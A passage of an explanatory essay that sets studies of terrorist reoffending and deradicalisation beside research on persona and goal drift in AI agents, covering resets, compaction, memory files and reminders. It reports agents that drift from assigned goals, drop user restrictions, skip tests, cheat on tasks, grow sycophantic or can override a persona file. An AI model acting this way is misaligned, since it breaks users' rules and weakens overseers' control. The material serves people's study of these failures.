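Reoffending rates depend on what researchers count and how long they track people after release, though reoffending seems a firmer measure than attitudes. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism's *Re-Offending by Released Terrorist Prisoners* (2022) notes that some studies count only convictions that lead to prison, while others include lapses such as failing to report to a parole officer. Most studies cover three to five years, but some stop after two.

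The best recent figures come from Belgium. In *Recidivism After Terrorism Convictions in Belgium*, Vande Velde and Mine (2026) examined the records of 407 people convicted of terrorism offenses between 2006 and 2024. They excluded people convicted in their absence, whose later lives are hard to trace. They counted someone as a reoffender if a court convicted them again for an offense begun after their first terrorism conviction. By November 2024, ten people (2.5 percent) had a new terrorism conviction, and 76 (18.7 percent) had a new conviction of any kind. Just over half of the reoffenders' first new offenses were traffic violations.

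Vande Velde and Mine treat their new figures as lower bounds. Follow-up in this study began at conviction, so some of the 407 had little opportunity to reoffend. The records do not show how long anyone spent in prison, but the researchers suspect that longer sentences explain why leaders of terrorist groups had a lower risk of reoffending than people who had only given material help. Courts and record-keepers are also slow to record new offenses. None of the 80 people convicted in 2022 or later had a recorded new offense. In an earlier round of the same research, with data to 2020, the rates were only 1.1 percent for terrorism and 9.9 percent for any offense.

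Still, most studies put reoffending for terrorism between 1 and 5 percent. Renard's *Exploring the gap between the fear of terrorist recidivism and the evidence* used a broader measure, any return to terrorist activity, and found a rate below 5 percent among 557 jihadi convicts in Belgium since 1990. The Combating Terrorism Center's *The Threat from Europe's Jihadi Prisoners and Prison Leavers* also reports a low rate for Britain, though the rate was appreciably higher when it included people whose earlier crimes were extremist but not terrorist. Among cases with known dates, the median time before re-engagement was two and a half years, so a study that followed people for two years would have missed more than half of those cases.

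Pakistan's Mishal center reports that 1 percent of the 1,478 people it released between 2010 and 2015 reoffended. That figure and the Saudi rate of 1 to 2 percent fall within the range that researchers find for terrorism offenders generally, so a program that had no effect might report similar rates.

Comparing rates before and after a reform is not much safer. Of 43,319 detainees whom US forces in Iraq released between 2004 and 2007, 3,145 (about 7 percent) were detained again. After the camps introduced screening and rehabilitation, the number was 28 of 8,546 (about 0.3 percent). But Basra points out that the insurgency was changing at the time and the US was moving away from mass detention. The later group probably also had less time to be caught again.

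### Why a real effect is hard to detect

Suppose that 5 percent of released offenders return to terrorism without a program, and that a program cuts this to 2.5 percent. Halving the rate would be a great success. A researcher wants an 80 percent chance of detecting it (the study's power) and accepts a 5 percent risk of finding a difference where none exists. A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group:

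n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [(0.05 × 0.95) + (0.025 × 0.975)] / (0.05 − 0.025)² ≈ 900

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5 percent risk and the 80 percent power. The square brackets contain the random variation in the two groups, and the denominator is the square of the difference between the two rates, so halving the difference requires about four times as many people if the variation stays the same.

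The entire Belgian sample, from almost two decades of convictions, would fill less than half of one group. A study that split that sample into two equal groups would detect the improvement only about one time in four. If the rate without a program is closer to Belgium's 2.5 percent, a study would need about 1,850 people in each group to detect a halving of the rate.

Researchers can get around this by choosing a more common outcome. About 210 people in each group would be enough to detect a halving of Belgium's general reoffending rate of 18.7 percent, but most of the offences counted might be driving offences. Surveys of attitudes also need far fewer people because they collect data from every participant instead of relying on the few who reoffend, but they bring back the problem of whether people answer honestly.

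Engineers can test remedies for persona drift much more easily. They can replay the same drifted conversation thousands of times, with and without the remedy, and they don't have to release anyone to measure the result.

### A year of compliance, then an attack

Usman Khan's case shows that an offender's good conduct can mislead his supervisors. The fullest account is the Chief Coroner's *Inquests Arising from the Deaths in the Fishmongers' Hall Terror Attack* (2021).

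British police arrested Khan in 2010, when he was 19, and he later admitted wanting to set up a militant training camp in Kashmir. Intelligence reports from his years in prison consistently described him as a leading extremist who bullied and radicalized others. In April 2018, a prison psychologist assessed him with the ERG22+ and found his commitment to extremism remained strong. Shortly before his release that December, there was intelligence that he intended to carry out an attack.

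Outside prison, he seemed to do well. He wore a GPS tag, lived in a probation hostel and kept away from his old associates. He saw his probation officer regularly and had two mentors, one for theology and one for practical matters. The police and MI5, the domestic security service, investigated him throughout and found no significant suspicious activity. In May 2019, his probation officer lowered his risk rating from "very high" to "high" without a full reassessment. A new ERG22+ report, almost finished by November, was very optimistic and suggested that his assessed risk had fallen markedly.

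Meanwhile, his situation was getting worse. In September he moved into his own flat. His mentoring ended abruptly, so he lost one of his few social contacts and his supervised internet access for job searches. Assessors had already identified isolation as a risk for him. On November 29, 2019, he traveled alone to London for an event run by Learning Together, a Cambridge University program in which students and prisoners take courses together. He killed Jack Merritt and Saskia Jones there and injured other people before police shot him dead.

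The Chief Coroner's report warns of "deceptive compliance" and faults the officials for relying too much on the fact that Khan had not visibly broken his conditions. It contrasts them with the prison psychologist, who had distinguished the absence of bad behavior from evidence of good behavior. Khan had also told lies that officials could have checked. He said he had planned to build a mosque or a religious school, which contradicted his guilty plea, and that he had stood up to extremists in prison, when he had been one of the leading extremists there. His probation officer gave these lies very little weight. The jury found that his "poster boy" image had led to a "blind spot" to his risks.

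Nobody knows when Khan decided to attack. He may have been deceiving people from the day of his release, or he may have turned back to violence as he became more isolated. The inquest left open whether the loss of his mentor played a part. Whether he was deceiving people all along or relapsed in isolation matters for prevention, because closer checks would address the first problem and steadier support the second.

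For engineers, the equivalent of the psychologist's evidence of good behavior would be good replies in the situations that used to produce bad ones.

Greater suspicion also causes problems. In French prison units that assess inmates for radicalization, psychologists felt pressure to find something dangerous. Inmates adapted by putting on an act, for instance shaking hands with female staff to avoid looking like fundamentalists.

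False alarms are also hard to avoid when the event is rare. A hypothetical test might flag 80 percent of future terrorist reoffenders and wrongly flag 10 percent of everyone else. In a group of 1,000 people with the Belgian reoffending rate, it would correctly flag 20 of the 25 reoffenders and wrongly flag about 98 others, so roughly five out of six alarms would be false. Even this test is better than any known test, since Basra found no proven and reliable way to tell whether a participant is concealing extremist beliefs.

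## Leaving the setting: context resets, summaries and memory

Exit programs work mainly on the person. Another approach is to change the person's surroundings, on the theory that old friends and routines pull people back into extremism. For a drifted language model, the closest equivalent is a context reset.

### Moving away and starting over

Some of the evidence that moving away helps comes from research on ordinary crime. People who choose a new neighborhood after prison may already be more determined to change, so comparing them with those who go home proves little. Hurricane Katrina reduced this problem because it damaged homes in New Orleans, and some former prisoners who would otherwise have gone back settled elsewhere. *Residential change as a turning point in the life course of crime* uses that damage to isolate the effect of moving. Parolees who moved to a different parish (Louisiana's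 equivalent of a county) were substantially less likely to return to prison in the first three years than those who went back to their old one. These parolees were not extremists, though, and an extremist who moves can often find the same movement online.

*Addicted to Hate* (Simi, Blee and colleagues, 2017) likens leaving white supremacism to a struggle against addiction. Unwanted thoughts, feelings and bodily reactions continue after people leave, and their surroundings can trigger them.

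A full context reset erases the model's memories but often leaves its setting unchanged, because the same user returns with the same task. Relocation does almost the opposite, since a person who moves away from an extremist group still remembers it. Neither study of people mentions language models, so this parallel is an inference.

A reset works only if it removes the old context. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested models that traded stocks for a fictional hedge fund. Their instructions were to maximize profit, while messages pressed them to favor the environment. On their own, the newer models kept to the profit goal for 30 steps. The researchers also had them take over conversations from GPT-4o mini, an older model that had drifted. Alibaba's Qwen3 235B and the standard version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash continued its drift, even though their instructions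 still stated the goal. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the goal.

This experiment was about goals, not personas, and used only ten runs per condition. Still, it shows that a model that had not drifted before can pick up drift from a transcript.

### Drift in real coding sessions

ContextEcho, Ding and colleagues' benchmark, tests whether ordinary work has a similar effect on personas. The long session described earlier, which was given to 23 models, is one of 57 donated by 29 people. Of these, 32 came from Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and 25 from OpenAI's Codex CLI. The sessions ranged from 28 to 2,484 user turns. Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3 32B were tested on all 57, and several other models on smaller samples.

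The researchers put each of their 25 questions to a copy of the session's context and then discarded the copy, so the questions could not affect the session itself. The filler they used for comparison matched the session's turn structure as well as its length. A judge model, which did not know which text had come first, scored each answer on the 0-to-3 scale for assistant-like manner. The measure of drift is a subtraction:

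drift gap = average score after filler − average score after the real session

For Claude Haiku 4.5, the gap was 0.83 (2.23 − 1.40) on five coding-related questions, such as whether it ever gets tired of helping with bugs. Among the 22 models tested at all 12 points of the long session, the gap ranged from −0.15 to 0.83. It was zero for nearly every model on factual questions, such as 7 times 8, so the session had not simply confused them.

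The filler controls for length but contains no real work, so the researchers also tried shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated projects. These shifted the answers about as much as the original session did. The kind of material in the context seems to matter more than the particular history, which fits the earlier conclusion that drift is mostly a response to a situation.

Drift also appeared early. A closer look at the start of the long session found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 at the first step. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had almost no gap at step 5 but reached 0.68 by step 25. Claude Opus 4.1 showed no clear drift in the first 1,500 steps. Across all 57 sessions, Sonnet 5 already had a gap at the first checkpoint, and it then declined slightly. The main measurements gave the model only a fixed-length window of the session, which could have hidden a slow build-up, but a rerun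 with complete contexts found almost no change over the session.

If drift can appear within 25 steps, an agent that restarts every 500 steps could spend most of its time drifted.

### How much the judges disagreed

The average size of the effect is much less certain than its timing. For Sonnet 5 across the 57 sessions, the mean gap was 0.165 using scores from the main judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. When Ding and colleagues had judges from five model families score the answers, the judges' averages ranged from −0.116 to 0.166, so by at least one judge's scores, Sonnet 5 was slightly more assistant-like after real work than after filler. The five-judge consensus was 0.037, about 1 percent of the scale.

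The disagreement between judges matters less for models that drift strongly. Two judges scored the same 250 answers from Haiku 4.5, and their scores gave gaps of 0.90 and 0.82. Every judge family also found more drift in Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 than in Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. In a September 2026 extension, the main judge's scores gave a gap of 1.20 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.01 for GPT-6, so some newer models still drift.

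Some of the evidence can be measured without a judge. When asked for a single command with no introduction, Sonnet 4.6 typically gave an answer about seven times as long after the real session as after filler. Real sessions clearly change how some models respond, but an average drift score across models and judges is a poor guide to how any one model responds.

### What a summary keeps and loses

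There was no clear evidence that compaction, which replaces a long conversation with a short summary, worked as a partial reset for Sonnet 5. Across the 169 compactions in the 57 sessions, the model's drift gap fell by an average of only 0.03. The 95 percent confidence interval for the change ran from −0.074 to 0.019, so the true change may have been zero.

Ding and colleagues decided in advance to treat any change smaller than 0.08 as negligible, which is a generous margin when the average gap is only 0.165. The result rules out a complete reset, which would have lowered the gap by the full 0.165, but compaction could still have removed up to 0.074, or about 45 percent of the drift.

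Compaction evidently does not keep a session free of drift, but the timing of the questions also leaves it unclear whether the summary passed the drift on. In the long session, the researchers took the copy for the "after" measurement 100 steps after each compaction. Some models had drifted within 25 steps of the session's start, so drift might have disappeared with the old conversation and returned with the new work.

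Summaries can also lose the instructions that restrained the agent. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) asked agents to rebuild a program without copying the original, wrapping it in new code or using the internet. On average, the first summary omitted about one of these three rules, and the tenth omitted about two. Later summaries drew on earlier ones, so a lost rule could seldom be recovered. Rules were lost even though the summarizing prompt included an explicit instruction to keep constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73.

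The same pattern appeared in 44 real coding sessions. Summaries lost 6 percent of the instructions about what to build, but 36 percent of those about how to work and 37 percent of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suspect that models write down what they need to continue the task, and leave out prohibitions because they can continue without them.

Salle and colleagues did not find that the missing rules caused cheating, which began before the first compaction in their runs. Losing rules could still be dangerous in other settings. In an example from *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), the summary drops a user's restriction and turns the task into deleting promotional and spam emails. The paper's remedy is to extract such restrictions and store them separately from the summary. Whether a rule survives compaction can also depend on where it was written. The software that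 Salle and colleagues used restored the system prompt after each compaction, but not the first user message, which contained the rules.

### What a reset costs

A reset also discards useful information. Ding and colleagues stopped the long session at 25 points where the agent was about to use a tool, such as a command that edits a file. They asked three models to make the next tool call and compared its details with the original call. On a scale from 0 to 1, the match was 0.15 to 0.22 higher when the models had read the real session than when they had read an equally long session on another task.

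Ding and colleagues attribute this to task information in the context, such as file paths and error messages, rather than to the drift. For Sonnet 4.6, the improvement was 0.32 when the recent work matched the next task and only 0.02 when it didn't. The samples were small, and the comparison left out points where a model failed to produce a usable call. When the researchers counted those failures as zero, all three models still improved, but the improvement was statistically significant for only one. A separate test on new tasks found no consistent effect, so the session context helped mainly with unfinished work from that session.

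A reset therefore does less harm when the agent can find the lost information elsewhere. Salle and colleagues forced compaction at different points and found that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 performed about equally well at each one, apparently because they could reread their own files. But GPT-5.3-Codex's score on reproducing machine-learning papers fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 when it had to compact more often.

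This gives engineers a reason to have agents keep notes, but the notes can bring the drift back.

### When the agent keeps notes

An agent with saved notes is more like the person who moved away, because it carries part of the old setting into the new one. The notes may have more influence than the conversation they came from. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. They simulated conversations in which a user held a mistaken belief, then asked the model a related question. Some models saw the full conversation, while others saw only short memories that a commercial memory system had extracted from it.

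On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched from a correct answer to the user's mistaken one in 5.7 percent of cases after reading the whole conversation. It did so in 41.2 percent of cases with memories from a system called Mem0. The rates were much lower on science questions, at 1.1 and 3.5 percent.

Bensal and colleagues attribute much of the problem to omissions by the memory system, which may save the user's opinion without the assistant's objection. With Mem0, whether the assistant had supported the user or pushed back made almost no difference on moral questions. But the rate fell from 42.1 to 6.9 percent when the user admitted the mistake. If a reset deletes the conversation but keeps the memories, the error can therefore remain without the correction.

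Stored preferences can also affect unrelated work. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, gave agents memories about a user's private life and then a professional task. In one scenario, the user liked to skim novels, and the agent had to check a large product catalog before merging it. Because of the memory, the agent might choose a "quick" check over a "comprehensive" one. Across eight models, such memories pushed between 38 and 83 percent of the critical settings in a worse direction, compared with 5 to 12 percent for neutral memories. The researchers had refined the scenarios to produce as much drift as possible, so these are worst-case rates.

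In Llama 3.3 70B, the one model whose activations were examined, the memories moved activations in the same direction as explicit instructions to behave that way, so a note about a user's impatience can work much like an instruction to hurry.

Damage from memory can appear suddenly. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports a service scenario in which an agent that learned from its past interactions behaved safely until round 60, when its safety collapsed. In one of the paper's tests, the models showed no unsafe behavior without memory.

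Switching memory off does not always solve the problem. In *PersistBench* (2026), doing so greatly reduced sycophancy, but about 30 percent of answers still failed the test. The judge could see the user's stored beliefs even when the model could not, so it may have mistaken some coincidental agreement for sycophancy. But some of the remaining failures probably come from the model's ordinary tendency to agree, which no reset removes.

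### A coding agent with four stores

Many agents keep information in several places. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes agents running on OpenClaw, software that loads separate files for persona, operating instructions and long-term memory into the context. It matters which of an agent's stores a reset clears, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a coding agent is working on an online shop. At the start, the developer tells it never to change the customer database without asking. As a deadline approaches, the developer complains about slow tests and praises quick fixes. The agent becomes curt and starts skipping tests. By the end of the day, there are traces of this in four stores:

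- The conversation contains the database rule, the developer's complaints and the agent's own careless replies.
- A summary, which the software requested when the conversation grew too long, lists the finished work and mentions that the user wants quick fixes. It omits the database rule.
- The memory file, which loads in every session, contains the line "User hates waiting for tests."
- The project notes, which the agent reads before planning its work, record the payment settings and advise skipping tests for small changes.

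The developer now has several ways to start again:

| Action | Conversation | Summary | Memory file | Project notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch models in the same session | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Compact the session again | Replaced | Rewritten | Kept | Kept |
| Open a new session | Gone | Gone | Kept | Kept |
| Open a new session and clear the memory file | Gone | Gone | Gone | Kept |
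| Clear all four stores | Gone | Gone | Gone | Gone |

If the model is switched, the new one still receives the old transcript, as in the stock-trading experiment. Compacting removes the careless replies, but the new summary may repeat the wish for quick fixes, and the database rule is still missing. The agent might then be polite and productive but still willing to change customer records without asking.

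A new session removes the conversation and the summary. The memory file still loads, so the agent may skip the tests on its first task. If the developer clears that file too, the agent may start carefully, then find the advice about small changes in the project notes. It could follow that advice and save the preference to memory again.

Clearing all four stores removes these traces, but it also deletes the payment settings, and the developer has to explain the project again. The code remains, and an agent that finds many untested changes in it may take them as the project's normal practice. If the developer still praises shortcuts, or other agents on the project take them, the drift can begin again.

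A more selective repair would delete the two lines about tests, keep the payment settings and put the database rule in the system prompt. Nobody can edit a relocated person's memories this way. The lines to delete are hard to identify, because "User hates waiting for tests" looks like a harmless fact about the user. *DriftGuard* (2026) proposes estimating, while an agent is running, how much each retrieved memory contributes to a change in the agent's behavior. Its evaluation covers memories that attackers planted, and it may work less well on preferences a user sincerely expressed.

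Engineers can also stop an agent from rewriting its own character. The persona file in *Is this machine playing?* includes an instruction not to modify it, which an agent can disregard. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), the agents instead had no permission to write to the persona file, a restriction meant to prevent personality drift. This protects the persona description but not the memory file, which the agent must update to be useful.

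After a restart, someone also has to check that the software has loaded everything it should. Fraile Navarro found that a missing persona description, which caused Paul's failure, can be hard to notice. Some sessions returned to normal conversation after the user contradicted the agent, but only 1 of 18 agents without the description answered as Paul when asked who the user was talking to, compared with all 17 agents that had it.

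## Mentoring and reminders: repeating the system prompt

An agent can stop following a persona description that is still in its context. Engineers often respond by repeating some or all of the description. The closest human counterpart is a mentor who meets a client regularly and keeps returning to what the client is trying to change. How well the comparison holds depends on why the agent stops following the description and what repeating it does.

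### Why instructions lose force

*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) offered an early explanation. The researchers had two copies of Meta's LLaMA2-chat-70B talk to each other for eight rounds under different system prompts, such as one to reply in French and another to sound joyful. At each round, they replaced the latest message with a test question, and a short program checked whether the answer followed the system prompt. Over 200 conversations, average compliance fell markedly within the eight rounds. The tested copy also began to follow its partner's instruction, which it could only pick up from the partner's messages.

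Li and colleagues suspected that drift comes from the way models weigh their context. To write each token, a model gives different weights to all the earlier tokens. It does this in many parallel units called attention heads, and in each head the weights add up to 1. As the conversation grows, the same total is spread over more tokens, while the system prompt stays the same length. In one head of LLaMA2-7B, a smaller model, the system prompt's share stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply between turns.

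They call this "attention decay" and treat it as a hypothesis, because they had only seen attention fall in a model of one size and compliance fall in a model of another. They then tried to slow the drift by raising the system prompt's share of attention. Their method replaces that share, π, with π^k, where k is between 0 and 1, and shrinks the other weights to match. With k = 0.5, a share of 0.10 becomes about 0.32. The method reduced drift, which fits the hypothesis but doesn't prove it, since extra attention might strengthen an instruction regardless of what had weakened it.

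Li and colleagues also tried repeating the system prompt before the user's messages. Repetition did better than the attention method in later turns but worse in earlier ones, and it used a good deal of the context. Both methods lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test, and stronger versions lowered it more.

Attention decay to the system prompt can't explain every case of drift. Lu and colleagues gave their models no system prompt, and Qwen still left its default persona.

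Coding agents show a similar loss of compliance. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026), the odds that an agent followed an instruction fell by about 5.6 percent with each further function it wrote. At a steady rate, an agent that began at 90 percent compliance would be at about 83 percent ten functions later. The actual decline was uneven, and the researchers noticed it only while exploring their data. They also distinguish between an agent that ignores an instruction from the start and one that follows it at first and then stops. Only the second has drifted. The first may never have loaded the instruction, and it needs a repair to its software, as Paul did.

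### The pull of earlier replies

A model's own earlier replies can also weaken an instruction. In *We Are What We Repeatedly Do*, Robinette, Hard and colleagues (2026) built conversations of up to 50 turns from existing exchanges and gave each an instruction, such as to answer in bullet points. The earlier replies all followed the instruction in some conversations and all broke it in others. In the rest, the researchers left the replies unchanged. Four older models from Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama families then answered a final question.

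The pattern of earlier replies affected the final answer more than the number of times the instruction appeared. With the smaller models, stating the instruction at all made little difference if the earlier replies had followed it. Compliance was highest when the replies had followed the instruction and every user message repeated it.

On this account, a model continues the pattern in its context, so each lapse makes the next one more likely. This is a reason to give reminders early, when they have fewer lapses to outweigh.

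In a second experiment, Robinette and colleagues inserted one disobedient reply into an otherwise obedient conversation, five turns before the final question. They then applied a remedy whenever they detected a reply that broke the instruction. With Gemma 2 27B and 50-turn conversations, 32 percent of final answers complied without any remedy. Repeating the instruction raised this to 76 percent, while rewriting the bad replies to comply raised it only to 40 percent. If bad examples had been the whole problem, rewriting them should have worked about as well as repeating the instruction, so this model also benefited from having the instruction nearby.

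Longer corrections were not always better. One remedy was to explain the failure, supply a corrected reply and repeat the instruction. This lowered average compliance from 56.7 to 53.7 percent for the smaller Gemma 7B. Robinette and colleagues attribute the drop to instructions that ban a word, because the correction kept repeating the banned word and the model came to treat it as allowed.

All of these instructions were in user messages, so the results may not apply to system prompts. They were also simple rules that a program could check, and a persona is harder to specify.

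### Whether drift levels off

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drift No More?* that drift settles at a stable level, rather than growing without limit as it might if each lapse led to more, and that reminders lower this level. They had models play customers with fixed goals, such as exchanging a keyboard, and compared each model's probabilities for the next token with those of GPT-4.1, which was given the same goal and conversation. They measured the difference with KL divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match.

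Without reminders, the divergence stayed within a fairly narrow range. Restating the goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered the average divergence by 6 to 12 percent in the three models tested. A judge model's ratings of how well the customer kept to its goal and character rose from 2.7–2.9 out of 5 to 3.3–3.4.

The evidence for a stable level is weaker. To estimate the level, Dongre and colleagues fitted a line to the change in divergence from one turn to the next:

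change = a + b × current divergence

The level is where the expected change is zero, which equals −a/b. With reminders, the estimated level fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama 3.1 8B but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for Llama 3.1 70B, although the text describes a consistent fall.

The fit for the 8B model also undermines the idea that drift settles. A disturbance dies out in this equation only if b is between −2 and 0. With reminders, b was −2.44, which describes swings that grow larger each turn. For the 70B model, b was close to −1, so one turn's divergence barely predicted the next. This resembles Lu and colleagues' finding that the latest message largely determines a model's position. The runs were short, so none of these fits is very reliable, and the measured averages are better evidence that reminders help.

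### What to repeat and when

In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, published in September 2026, Leins, Haase and colleagues compared different reminders. They ran 1,200 conversations of 28 turns in which a model played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash or Qwen 3.6 35B played the student, and DeepSeek always played the friend. The student had frequent symptoms in half the conversations and moderate symptoms in the other half.

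After every four turns, all four models rated the student's latest messages on 18 symptoms, each from 0 to 3, for a total between 0 and 54. Without any intervention, the average total fell from 27.5 to 7.6, so most of the assigned behavior had disappeared by the end.

The researchers tested three kinds of correction:

- a two-sentence reminder to keep to the persona in the system prompt;
- the full persona description, word for word;
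- a new instruction of two to four sentences, in which a separate monitor model addressed the specific lapse.

They gave the first two corrections either on a fixed schedule, after the second, fourth and sixth ratings, or whenever the score had moved about 4.3 points from its starting value. They tested the third only with the score-based trigger. With a group that received no correction, this made six conditions of 200 conversations each.

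| Correction | Timing | Change in score per rating, after the second | Decline slowed by | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | −2.39 | | 7.6 |
| Short reminder | Fixed schedule | −1.86 | 22% | 10.9 |
| Short reminder | Detected drift | −1.74 | 27% | 10.6 |
| Full description | Fixed schedule | −1.56 | 35% | 13.2 |
| Full description | Detected drift | −1.47 | 38% | 12.9 |
| Instruction for the lapse | Detected drift | −0.32 | 87% | 18.9 |

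All five interventions slowed the drift, but none stopped it. Overall, the full description did somewhat better than the short reminder. For the persona with moderate symptoms, the short reminder was not clearly better than no intervention. Leins and colleagues suggest that a general reminder may be enough to bring back a striking character but may give too little guidance for a subtle one.

The benefit of each correction was brief. On the fixed schedule, scores rose by an average of 0.8 points from one rating to the next when the full description appeared between them, and fell by an average of 5.2 points when it did not. The 5.2-point drop exaggerates the contrast because it includes the steep early decline before any correction. Still, one would expect the effect to be brief, because the software removed each correction from the context after a single reply.

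Correcting the model only when drift was detected worked no better overall than correcting it on a schedule. Drift typically triggered the two standard corrections four or five times, compared with three times on the schedule. One likely reason is that a trigger responds only after the behavior has changed. Leins and colleagues tested only one trigger, so a more sensitive or more selective one might do better.

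Other systems time their reminders differently. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent that receives a short reminder just before a decision it tends to get wrong, such as finishing without running the tests. In *Remember When It Matters* (2026), a separate memory agent checks in at fixed intervals and decides whether to give a targeted reminder or stay silent. This design fits what Leins and colleagues found, because it checks in on a schedule and uses monitoring to decide what to say.

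### What the 87 percent result means

The instruction written for the specific lapse worked far better than the other corrections, and it was better for both personas. The monitor wrote it using the persona description, the last four messages and a table comparing each symptom's current rating with its rating at the start. For example, if the student had become unusually attentive, the instruction might be to lose track of the friend's question.

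The 87 percent figure covers only the decline after the second rating, when corrections could begin to have an effect. Over the whole conversation, the average score in this condition fell by 7.7 points, from 26.6 to 18.9. Only about 1.6 of those points were lost over the last five intervals, at a rate of 0.32 points per rating. The student lost roughly 6 points before any correction and did not regain them, although the monitor's target was the starting score. The instructions prevented most of the further drift but did little to reverse the earlier drift.

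Leins and colleagues call this comparison exploratory. Compared with the full description, the tailored instruction added information about the recent conversation, detailed ratings, newly written text and a second model, any of which might account for much of the improvement. The study also did not test the tailored instruction on a fixed schedule, so it cannot separate the effect of the instruction's content from the effect of its timing.

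Another problem with the ratings is that the same 18 symptoms guided the corrections and measured their success, so the monitor may have raised the scores without making the student more convincing in other ways. The starting score also came from the model's own first performance, so a poor portrayal at the start would have become the standard.

Above all, the study tested only models assigned a student persona, so it does not show that any of these corrections can restore a default persona. Leins and colleagues left out default personas because earlier work had found that they drifted little in this kind of conversation. Restoring a drifted assistant might be easier because training pulls a model toward its default persona, but a separate experiment would have to test this.

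### A single corrective exchange

Ding and colleagues came closer to such an experiment, because they tried to restore the assistant manner after real coding sessions. They inserted a scripted exchange of about 78 tokens between the session and a test question. It had two user messages, each with a prepared reply. The first message reminded the model that it was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences, continuity between sessions or opinions about its relationship with the user. The second asked for a single command with no introduction or formatting, and gave "ls" as the example answer to "list files in the current directory".

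On nearly all the models, this exchange raised scores for assistant-like manner on five coding-related questions almost to the maximum of 3. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still scored the maximum after 20 further exchanges, and Claude Sonnet 5 stayed near it about 100 messages later. Repeating the exchange every 30 messages made little difference. When the researchers instead restated the session's original goal, the scores drifted back toward those of sessions with no intervention.

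The corrective exchange raised both models' scores well above the baseline that the researchers had used to measure drift, which was each model's score after meaningless filler. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.93 after the real session and 0.88 after filler, so by this measure it had not drifted at all, yet it scored 2.77 with the corrective exchange. Sonnet 4.5 rose from 0.83 after the real session to 3.00 with the exchange, compared with 1.47 after filler.

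The reminder also came close to giving away the answers. It told the model that it had no aesthetic preferences, and one of the five questions asked what kind of code it found most beautiful. A high score shows that the model applied the reminder, but is weaker evidence of how it would behave in situations the reminder didn't cover.

Comparing the two parts supports this reading, because each repaired little beyond what it addressed. With only the identity reminder, the models' answers to the questions scored near the maximum, but only about 30 percent of replies to a separate request followed its format of one bare command. With only the example command, about 95 percent followed the format, but the answers to the questions remained as drifted as before. The tailored instructions in the student experiment may also have worked so well because they named the behavior that the judges would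 rate.

Where the reminder appears also matters. When Ding and colleagues put similar identity content in the system prompt of four Claude models, it scored 0.15 to 0.43 points lower than the exchange in the conversation. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* reports noticeably better compliance when reminders arrive as user messages rather than system messages. Both results suggest that models give particular weight to recent conversation, though other differences between the two kinds of message could also explain them.

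The example command was not needed for the assistant manner. Ding and colleagues gave Sonnet 5 the written instructions without the example, once before the session and again just before the question. The average score was 2.99, compared with 2.91 for the original exchange.

### What the placebo repaired

A corrective exchange might help because of its content or just because it interrupts the session with something short and orderly. To separate these explanations, Ding and colleagues wrote placebo exchanges that had the same four-message structure but didn't mention the persona. In one, the user asked for bare unit conversions, and the example answer gave two kilometers in meters as "2000".

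On the questions about manner, Sonnet 5 averaged 1.54 with no exchange, 2.00 with the unit conversions and 2.91 with the real correction. The placebo therefore produced about a third of the improvement:

(2.00 − 1.54) / (2.91 − 1.54) ≈ 0.34

The other two-thirds depended on the content of the correction.

The result was different for output format, where the correction's persona content made no detectable difference. The researchers tested Sonnet 5 on 20 sessions, using four formats that the correction had never demonstrated, including a small table and a list of words in reverse order. A program checked the output. Without any exchange, 82.1 percent of outputs met the requirements, compared with 90.2 percent with the correction and 89.4 percent with the placebo. Most of the benefit had gone about 100 messages later. Even the improvement over no exchange was not statistically significant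 once the researchers allowed for the number of comparisons.

The failures help explain this. Nearly all of them contained the right answer inside code-block markers that the request had ruled out. The model was less likely to add the markers after a recent example of plain output, and it made no difference whether the example was about files or kilometers. This fits Robinette and colleagues' finding that models tend to continue the pattern of earlier replies. Renewed attention to the system prompt explains the effect less well, because the placebo repeated none of the prompt.

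So the exchange seems to work in at least two ways. It gives the model a recent format to copy, which is enough to tidy up the output. Its content also shows the model how to describe itself, which accounts for most of the change in manner. Neither effect requires the model to recover an earlier state, and the large rise in Opus 4.1, which had not drifted, suggests that no such recovery took place.

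Tidy output is therefore not evidence that a persona has returned. Engineers who test a reminder only on format might credit its description of the assistant with an improvement that a unit conversion would also have produced.

### Mentors and mass messages

Programs for people can also offer general or individual help. Counter-messaging campaigns challenge extremist propaganda with videos, posts or personal stories, usually aimed at a wide audience. A mentor meets one person and can respond to recent events in that person's life, such as an argument at home or a message from an old associate.

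A fixed reminder is like counter-messaging because its wording does not depend on what the recipient has just done. The monitor in the student experiment is more like a mentor, since it looked for the particular lapse and wrote a response to it. This comparison is an inference from how the interventions worked, and neither Leins and colleagues nor Ding and colleagues make it.

The only evidence for the parallel comes from an experiment on language models, in which tailored correction did much better than general reminders, though that result was exploratory. The Campbell review found no studies strong enough to show whether case management works for people, and Basra's review of prison programs leaves the success rate of mentoring unknown. Neither review shows that a mentor does more good than a general campaign. It would be a mistake to cite the 87 percent figure in support of mentoring,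 or to assume that tailored correction must work for models because mentoring seems sensible for people.

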